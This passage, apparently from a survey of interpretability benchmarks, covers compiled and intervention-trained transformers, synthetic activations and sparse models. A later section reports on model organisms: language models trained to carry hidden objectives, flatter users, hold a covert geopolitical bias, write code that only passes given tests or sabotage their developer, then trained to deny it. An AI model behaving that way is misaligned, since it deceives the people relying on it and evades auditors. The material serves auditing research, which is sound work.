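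The compiler then arranges the blocks in layers. The MLP block has to come before the head that uses its output, but every transformer layer begins with attention, so this program needs two layers. The attention in the first layer and the MLP in the second do nothing.

Finally, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices. For this program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, mainly the token and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

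Because of this layout, most of the weights are zero and nothing is in superposition. A component needs non-zero weights only for the few variables it uses. The matrix that carries information through the attention head has $14 \times 14 = 196$ entries, but it needs only one non-zero entry to read `is_x` and write to `frac_prevs`. Each variable also lines up with particular coordinates, so anyone who prints the activations can almost read the mechanism directly from them.

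Tracr has other limits. Its attention heads either select a position or ignore it. Its programs produce definite outputs, whereas the circuits in language models often make some next tokens slightly more or less likely. The networks it compiles also leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling step in ordinary transformers.

Writing RASP programs takes practice because you have to restructure familiar algorithms. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 programs and their compiled networks in *TracrBench*. They first asked GPT-4 to write the programs, got 49 correct ones, and wrote the rest by hand. A program counted as correct if it compiled, agreed with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs and passed Tracr's own validator, and if the compiled transformer agreed with the Python function on the same inputs. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP operations, and the longest uses 43.

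Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend these networks for testing methods but not for developing them, because a method tuned on such sparse weights may not work on anything else. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method could depend on properties that only trained networks have.

### What compression repairs

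Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix $W$ that converts between the original $D$ dimensions and a smaller number $d$. The training loss was

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{Loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \lVert h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\rVert^2\Big],$$

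where $f$ is the output of the compiled network, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed network. The first term preserves the answers, and the second is meant to preserve the steps that lead to them.

The network for `frac_prevs` worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the important variables mostly kept their own dimensions, the codes for the irrelevant tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, and the position codes had overlapping directions. Compression therefore creates some superposition, but it doesn't change the network's structure. Gupta and colleagues point out that components made entirely of zeros stay in the compressed network.

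Compression can also make the answer key wrong. Another program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many are smaller than each number and moving the number to that position. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The compiled network had a separate dimension for every possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the target position as a single number. This change would invalidate a key that lists feature directions, though a key that lists only the program's variables might still be correct.

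### Training the network to match internal steps

Interchange intervention training avoids hand-written weights altogether. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced it to make networks generalise better and easier to interpret, and others later used it to build test models. The builder assigns each variable $V$ of a program $P$ to some part $\Pi(V)$ of a network $N$. Training then performs the same interchange intervention on both and penalises any difference between the outputs:

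$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the input to both the program and the network, and $V \leftarrow s$ means setting $V$ to its value on another input, $s$.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example of why ordinary training is not enough. A network computes AND from two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with two hidden units:

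$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1, which is correct on all four inputs. Suppose $h_1$ is supposed to hold the first bit and $h_2$ the second. The researcher runs the network on the bits 0 and 1, but sets $h_1$ to its value on the bits 1 and 0. In the program both bits are now 1, so the output should be "true". In the network the sum is $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, so the output is "false". Each unit also depends slightly on the other unit's bit, and the intervention removes that contribution.

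Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the program and the network agree. In this example, the network agreed with the program on 26 of the 32 possible interventions, or 81.25%. A single training step on a failed case strengthened the main weights and lowered the threshold, and accuracy rose to 100%. If the loss is zero for every variable and every pair of inputs, the network responds to all these interventions exactly as the program does. In larger networks, researchers can test only a sample of pairs.

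### Components outside the circuit

This training never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so they can take part in the computation without penalty. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ using only one of its three components. The assigned component could hold $3x$ while the other two hold $x + 2$ and $-x$, and the network would output the sum of all three. The following table shows what happens when $x$ is 1 and some components take the values they have when $x$ is 5.

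| Replaced components | Sum | Output | Output the program predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 3 − 1 | 5 | 5 |
| $3x$ (assigned) | 15 + 3 − 1 | 17 | 17 |
| $x + 2$ | 3 + 7 − 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $-x$ | 3 + 3 − 5 | 1 | 5 |
| $x + 2$ and $-x$ | 3 + 7 − 5 | 5 | 5 |

Interchange intervention training checks only the first two rows, and the network passes both. An answer key listing only the assigned component would be wrong, because a method that also reported the other two would describe the network correctly.

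Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which resamples an unassigned component $U$ and penalises any change from the correct output $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

This rules out the network in the table, because replacing either unassigned component alone changes the answer. Strict training combines this loss with the interchange loss and the ordinary task error.

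As with OR gates, replacing one component at a time can still miss redundancy. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) suggest that two unassigned heads might learn to back each other up. They instead included each unassigned component in the intervention with 50% probability, so that training covers every combination. Random combinations can also reveal the cancelling pair in the last row of the table, which joint replacement alone would miss, because they sometimes change only one member of the pair.

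### The models in InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build the 86 transformers in InterpBench. The target for 85 of them was a compiled Tracr network. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The remaining model follows a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The original evaluation used this model and the 16 main Tracr-based models. Gupta and colleagues later added the other 69 models, which they trained with the random combinations that Anders and Garriga-Alonso had proposed.

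The new networks have the same layers as the compiled ones but more attention heads, up to four per layer. Each variable computed by a compiled MLP block is assigned to the new network's MLP block in the same layer, and each compiled head is assigned to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The remaining heads are distractors. In the model for `frac_prevs`, the first layer's MLP computes `is_x`, and one of the four heads in the second layer computes the average. The circuit therefore contains two of the network's ten components, and a random guess of two components has a 1 in 45 chance of being right.

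The model for indirect object identification has six layers, with each step of its circuit in a separate layer. Most of the models took between one and eight hours to train on one graphics processor, but a similar model for *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, took 70 hours on a faster one.

Most of the planted circuits are very small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the 163 components of 84 InterpBench circuits, an average of 1.94 per circuit. The largest circuit has 10 components, and 120 of the 163 are MLP blocks. Many programs apply one function to every token, such as squaring a number or checking whether it is prime, and a single lookup table can do this. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models available in 2024 and concluded that some did not work as intended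 and others had only memorised their answers. They considered five models the most robust, including the one for `frac_prevs`.

Strict training also doesn't work on every program. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs from TracrBench in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, only 8 of the resulting models passed the paper's check.

### Several circuits in one network

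A network that performs one small task has few features and is unlikely to put them in superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to build a more suitable network by training several circuits into one transformer, for tasks such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. Each circuit had its own attention heads, but the circuits shared MLP blocks. They hoped this sharing would lead individual neurons to serve unrelated tasks.

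Every input starts with a token that identifies the task to perform, and a spare attention head reads it. This complicates the interventions because replacing a letter sequence's task token with the one for brackets gives the bracket program letters it has no rule for. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such letters with random brackets.

They trained and released these networks but did not have time to check whether any neurons served several tasks. They also noticed a problem with using the networks to test sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder fails to find the expected features, the autoencoder might be at fault, or training might have produced different features from those the builder intended. High interchange accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows that a component carries the right variable but not how the component represents it.

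### Checking the planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 main models until it matched its program on every tested intervention, both on components in the circuit and on those outside it. They then ablated each component separately and measured how often the output changed. For the two models that output fractions, they counted a difference of 0.05 or more as a change.

With resampling, the circuit's components usually had large effects and those outside it had almost none. Networks trained without the strictness loss did much worse, and several components outside their circuits had large effects. Mean ablation confirmed the result for the strict models, but zero ablation did not. The table gives results for six of the models. The last column shows how often each model was still right when mean ablation replaced everything outside the circuit at once.

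| Task | Largest effect outside the circuit: resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 1% | 1% | 11% | 95% |
| Keep only the first copy of each token | 4% | 4% | 11% | 89% |
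| Detect spam words | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Classify emoji as positive or negative | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Zero ablation showed some effect outside the circuit in 8 of the 16 models. The strictness loss allows this because it only requires outside components to contribute the same amount on every input, and only zero ablation removes a constant contribution. If a network that computes $3x + 2$ kept the constant 2 in an outside component, zero ablation would change every answer. Consistent with this, most outside components with large effects had small activations that varied little. Gupta and colleagues could not explain a few others, and they acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be the whole mechanism. But they also regard zero ablation as unreliable, and in the spam detector, zero-ablating the circuit's own components changed no answers.

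The results in the last column are harder to dismiss. Without the other components, the `frac_prevs` circuit never came within 0.05 of the right fraction, and only 29% of its answers were within 0.1. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the unnatural activations from replacing many components at once. Their training method may also be a cause, because they replaced only one outside component at a time, so small contributions from several components could still add up. Either way, someone who judged the planted circuit by its faithfulness under mean ablation would reject it.

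The ground-truth circuit can also include unnecessary components. In a model that copies its input, one component of the circuit had no measurable effect under resampling or mean ablation, so a discovery method that correctly left it out would lose points.

These circuits are still much cleaner than those researchers have found by hand. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues measured an average effect of 2.8% for components in the published circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside.

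### How realistic the trained networks are

To see whether strict training produces ordinary-looking weights, Gupta and colleagues compared strictly trained networks with "natural" ones, transformers of the same size trained only to give the right answers. For `frac_prevs`, they made histograms of the weights and measured how much the distributions differed using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from the natural network was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. This is a weak test of realism, though, because rearranging the weights doesn't change the histogram.

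Gupta and colleagues made a more relevant comparison using the discovery method ACDC. At a range of thresholds, they ablated every component that ACDC rejected and measured the remaining network's accuracy. Across five tasks, the strictly trained networks' accuracy correlated with the natural networks' at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks. ACDC also generally found the planted circuits more easily in Tracr networks. Strict training therefore removes much of what makes compiled networks artificially easy, but the natural networks were tiny and each did a single task, so the comparison doesn't show that InterpBench resembles a language model.

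Gupta and colleagues found that the trained networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training had continued until agreement was perfect. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at the correct answer's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that answer. When $p$ is 0.9999, the gradient is only −0.0001, and the gradients in earlier layers shrink with it. Discovery methods that rely on gradients may be at a disadvantage on such networks.

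### A checklist for builders

1. Choose a program with several steps, at least one of which moves information between positions. If one lookup table can do the whole task, there is hardly any circuit to find.

2. Decide how detailed the answer key should be, and train at that level. InterpBench's training controls whole attention heads, so its key can't settle whether a head passes on a variable through the scores that decide where it attends or through the values it copies. A test of feature directions needs training that controls directions.

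3. Add distractors. Spare heads are a minimum, and other working circuits are better. In a compiled network, rotate the residual stream so that the variables no longer line up with single coordinates.

4. Choose inputs on which the interventions change the answer. Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a network can be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced". Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead mixed balanced strings with strings that failed in different specific ways.

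5. Train from several random starting points. After 20 passes through the data, Gupta and colleagues found that interchange accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, averaged over seven tasks.

6. Before release, test interventions on new inputs. Resample the outside components one at a time, in random groups and all together, then repeat with mean and zero ablation. Check that every component in the key has an effect, and correct the key if one doesn't.

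7. Publish the program, the map from variables to components, the test inputs and the tolerance for counting an answer as changed. Report the ablations that the planted circuit fails, so that testers don't use them to score discovery methods.

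## Planting known structure in language models and synthetic activations

The ground truth for compiled and intervention-trained networks is nearly complete, but these networks are small, perform simple tasks and contain few features. Builders can get closer to a language model in three ways, each with a drawback. They can generate only activations, with no network behind them, which lets them plant thousands of features. They can train a real language model with an architecture that makes its working parts easy to list, but training determines what those parts do. Or they can train a chosen behaviour into an existing language model without knowing how the model will produce it.

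### Generating activations without a network

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates synthetic activation vectors for training and testing sparse autoencoders. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, whereas many earlier synthetic tests had fewer than ten independent features.

Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 and a probability $p_i$ of being active, both of which stay the same for every sample. The directions start out random. A short optimisation then pushes them slightly apart, but a typical feature still has an overlap of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. As with words in a language, a few features are common and most are rare, with probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%.

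The generator then makes each activation vector in five steps.

1. It draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature and activates the feature if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a point on the bell curve. This threshold is 0.25 for a feature with a probability of 40% and 3.29 for one with 0.05%. Part of each $g_i$ comes from 25 random factors that all the features share, so some features tend to be active together.

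2. It gives each active feature a random strength $c_i$, usually around 4 or 5.

3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A root might stand for "animal" and one of its children for "dog". The generator deactivates any feature whose parent is inactive. If a parent is 20% stronger than its average, its active child also becomes 20% stronger.

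4. It allows each parent only one active child. If "dog" and "bird" are both active, it keeps one at random.

5. It adds everything up, along with a small constant vector $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

Steps 3 and 4 would make child features too rare, so the generator uses a higher probability for them in step 1. For a child of a parent with probability $p_P$, it uses

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{p_P}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}\Big),$$

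where $j$ runs over the child's siblings. Suppose a root is active in 10% of samples and each of its four children should be active in 2%. Each child should then be active in 20% of the samples that contain the parent. It has 0.6 active siblings to compete with on average, so the generator raises the 20% to 32%. If the draws are independent, competition between the siblings brings the child's overall rate back down to 1.97%.

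The resulting vectors have 34 active features on average and are about as long as activations from layer 10 of the language model Pythia-160M. One GPU can generate hundreds of thousands of them per second, and training an autoencoder on 200 million takes 15 to 20 minutes.

With synthetic activations, the ground truth includes every feature's direction and its strength on every sample. Testers can also change one property at a time, such as the number of dimensions or the depth of the trees, which they can't do with a language model. But there is no input text, later layer or output, so testers can't study what a feature does or look for a circuit.

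Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, which is true by construction in this benchmark. They argue that a type of autoencoder that fails even here is unlikely to work on a language model. To show that the features can be read from the activations, they trained a simple classifier on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most common features. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 0.974 out of 1.

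An autoencoder has no labels, though, and two aspects of the design make perfect recovery unlikely. The first is that the recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, so most features cannot have a latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect a language model's autoencoder always to have fewer latents than the model has features. The second is the hierarchy, in which about 66% of the planted features are active only when a parent is. Dorrell's conditions rule out such features in any dictionary that is optimal under the usual sparsity penalty.

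The lower-bound argument also assumes that real activations are at least as difficult as the synthetic ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. If real features were less correlated or less hierarchical, an autoencoder that fails the benchmark could do better on a language model. But several patterns that researchers had seen in autoencoders trained on language models also appear on the benchmark, which suggests that its settings are reasonable.

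### Sparse activations in a trained language model

Instead of generating sparse sums, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model that produces them. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight contribute at any token:

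$$\text{MLP}(h) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}_8\big(\max(0, V_{\text{in}}h)\big).$$

The matrix $V_{\text{in}}$ measures how well the input $h$ matches each neuron's input pattern, and $\text{TopK}_8$ sets all but the eight largest results to zero. Each remaining neuron adds its column of $V_{\text{out}}$, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The block's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors with known strengths, and a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find these vectors and strengths.

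Such a severe limit cost surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and different numbers of active neurons, and found that the loss on new text was roughly

$$1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $K$ is the number of active neurons and $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256. By this formula, a block with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons to reach the same loss.

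To check whether the neurons had understandable meanings, they sampled 100 and used a test like Heap and colleagues', in which a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to recognise texts that activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per MLP block | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
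| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192, with 8 active | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from sparsity, since the dense model of the same width scored much lower. Korznikov and colleagues also examined a separate sample of 20 neurons by hand, and each responded to a recognisable concept, such as loud noises, words for planning, or the moral at the end of a story. As with Heap and colleagues' random networks, though, a high score shows only that a neuron is easy to describe.

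Small groups of these neurons can also account for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting all but 11 of its 40,960 MLP neurons to zero preserved 95% of that probability, and setting only those 11 to zero preserved 20%. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve 95%, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Zero ablation is less unnatural here than in most networks because nearly every neuron is already at zero. But each circuit explains the prediction for only one prompt, and it leaves out the attention heads, which are not sparse.

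Korznikov and colleagues distinguish a structural ground truth from a semantic one. The list of active neurons and the vectors they add is certain, but the claim that each neuron stands for one concept rests on the interpretability scores and the examples. Training could have split a concept between several neurons or made one neuron represent two related concepts. A method that merged two neurons that always act together would score lower, though its description might be just as good. The reference also covers only the MLP outputs. The residual stream combines them with the attention heads' outputs, and no features were planted there.

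The sparse model can also help build a dense layer whose contents are approximately known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks, then measured which sparse and dense neurons were active together. Most of a typical sparse neuron's activity corresponded to about 20 dense neurons, while a typical dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron helped predict both body parts and expressions of time. Superposition should produce this pattern, since the dense block must fit the same information into an eighth as many neurons.

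### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the connections sparse instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore reads from and writes to only a few places, so a researcher can follow its connections individually.

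The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning procedure looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on that task.

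The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP block computes two values at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark and serves as a detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the second value, whose sign determines the mark the model writes.

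Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head applies a threshold to that average to detect a list inside a list. Because the average is an unreliable measure of nesting, Gao and colleagues predicted two errors. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model write only one bracket. The complete model made both errors, not only the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions about new inputs are better evidence for a mechanism than a good score on the sentences used to find it.

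The connections of a weight-sparse model are easy to list, but there is no ground truth for which ones perform a task. The published circuits come from a discovery method and some manual work, so scoring another method against them would measure agreement between two methods. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that some units still serve several purposes, especially in harder tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but also found evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the models compute.

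Explaining single weights avoids the pruning step. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The main obstacle to using weight-sparse models more widely is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

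### Hidden behaviours

Starting with a capable language model and training it to do something specific, such as flatter its users, takes far fewer resources. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. The trainers know the behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, so they can test only whether an investigator discovers the behaviour. An investigator who notices a latent that responds to "wonderful" might correctly guess that the model flatters people, even if that latent plays no part in producing the flattery.

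In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Such an exercise shows that an audit can succeed, but it involves only one model, and people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

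AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of teams, and 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

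Many of these models confessed to the implanted behaviour when asked, so each version then received one of two kinds of training against confession. The weaker kind taught it to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most tests had one additional tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool and finished each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, a generous standard.

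With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. Success rose to 58.0% with the most useful tool, in which another language model wrote many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that use the network's internals helped less. Five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations, have given investigating agents no clear advantage.

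An audit can fail even when the tool finds evidence of the behaviour. One model secretly wrote code that passed only the specific tests it was given. A sparse autoencoder gave the auditing agent a good clue by finding features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never identified the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To evaluate the autoencoder itself, one also has to check whether its output contained the relevant information.

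Measuring how often an investigator raises false alarms requires models with nothing hidden in them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models along with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports another test, in which an automated agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours through hundreds of parallel conversations.

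### A planted rule with known inputs

An auditor may be able to discover a model's hidden behaviour just by chatting with it, in which case a successful audit is weak evidence that the interpretability tool helped. To control for this, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten attributes. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them.

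A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other attributes, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases.

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can help. For the best possible predictor,

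$$0 \le \text{Acc}_{\text{with tool}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the model's decision on a new case $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the list of observed decisions and $V$ is the model's explanation. $I$ measures how much $W$ adds to what someone can learn about $Y$ from $X$, $D$ and $V$. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can improve the predictions.

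The table gives the average share of correct predictions. Relevance patching estimates from gradients how much each attribute affected the decision.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
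| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true. Otherwise, relevance patching was the most useful of these methods, while the autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues knew which attributes each rule used, so they could look for the reason in the tools' raw outputs. Whether an attribute belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% for either the autoencoder or the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations directly into words. The logit lens output depended mostly on which attribute was being tested, whether or not the decision depended on that attribute.

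Pando's answer key is more detailed than AuditBench's, but it still describes only behaviour. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models contain decision trees, and a model could follow the rule using any internal computation that gives the same answers. Researchers can therefore use the key to check whether a tool found the right attributes, but not whether a traced circuit is correct.

### The effect of the training method

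In AuditBench, audits succeeded most often on models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession (51.3%, averaged over the tools). They succeeded least often on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training (22.2%). The behaviours were the same, so an audit's success depended in large part on how the trainers had implanted them.

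This could mean that some types of training implant a behaviour more strongly. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ruled out most of this explanation by adjusting the training until different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. They implanted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained 61 models using seven methods, with some repeats, and another 96 to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk.

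An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models, but in only 16.3% on imitators, which learn from another model's ordinary answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers included the quirk in the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these gaps. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the usual training data leaves easily detected traces, which imitators lack because they learn from ordinary answers instead.

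Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking the following before using a model:

- It shows the behaviour when it should, and not otherwise.
- It keeps its general knowledge.
- It still converses normally.
- Its written reasoning looks like the original model's.
- Its activations on unrelated text don't give the behaviour away.

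The eleven earlier studies under review all measured how often the behaviour appeared, but none measured everything on the list. When Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the Pando models, they found that the models had lost some conversational ability and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Retraining them to prefer the right answer over the wrong one, instead of only imitating the right one, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most knowledge and conversational ability.

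The relationship is sometimes more complicated. Wang and colleagues also trained models with biases in medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. When the bias was racial, an interpretability tool revealed more about it in models with better medical knowledge. When the bias was about gender, the tool revealed less in models that conversed better. These are correlations, so they don't show that repairing a model changes the result of an audit.

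As a cheap remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

One model, which was biased toward recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, showed the bias as often at $q = 0.8$ as with full training. Lowering $q$ further brought the model even closer to the original, but at $q = 0.6$ the bias became too rare to be useful.

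### Comparing the constructions

The researcher can read all the weights in every construction that contains a network, so the table lists only what is known about the mechanism, the features or the behaviour.

| Construction | Known exactly | Assumed or inferred | Methods it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled network (Tracr) | The program and the location of each variable | That a method's score on artificial weights says something about trained ones | Circuit discovery and tests of proposed algorithms |
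| Intervention-trained network (InterpBench) | The program and the component assigned to each variable | That the assigned components do all the work, including on untested inputs | Discovery of whole components, and tests of proposed algorithms |
| Synthetic activations (SynthSAEBench) | Every feature direction, and its strength on every sample | That real features are also directions and have similar statistics | Feature learning |
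| Sparse activations (Sparse Transformer) | The active MLP neurons and the vector each one adds | That each neuron is a meaningful unit, and what it means | Feature learning on MLP blocks |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | The few connections that exist | Which connections perform a task, and what they mean | Methods that explain weights, and circuit discovery with an inferred answer key |
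| Implanted rule (Pando) | The rule and the attributes it uses | How the network encodes the rule, which it follows in more than 95% of cases | Tools for finding what a decision depends on |
| Implanted behaviour (AuditBench) | The behaviour that the trainers intended | The mechanism, and that the model has no other unusual behaviour | Complete audits, including the investigator's use of the tools |

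## Testing circuit-discovery methods

A circuit-discovery method scores each part of a network by its importance to a task, and the highest-scoring parts form the proposed circuit. If the model has a planted circuit, testers can compare the proposed circuit with it. Most such tests use InterpBench, a set of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known programs.

Most circuit-discovery methods score edges, where an edge is the contribution that one component makes to the input of a later one. A network with one attention head and one MLP block has six edges: input to head, input to MLP, input to output, head to MLP, head to output, and MLP to output. A researcher can replace what the MLP receives from the head without changing what the output receives directly from the head.

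### How the methods rank edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which tests edges directly, working from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, measures how much the network's output changes, and removes the edge if the change is below a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order in which ACDC visits a component's incoming edges (reverse, random or index) significantly affects how well it identifies a circuit.

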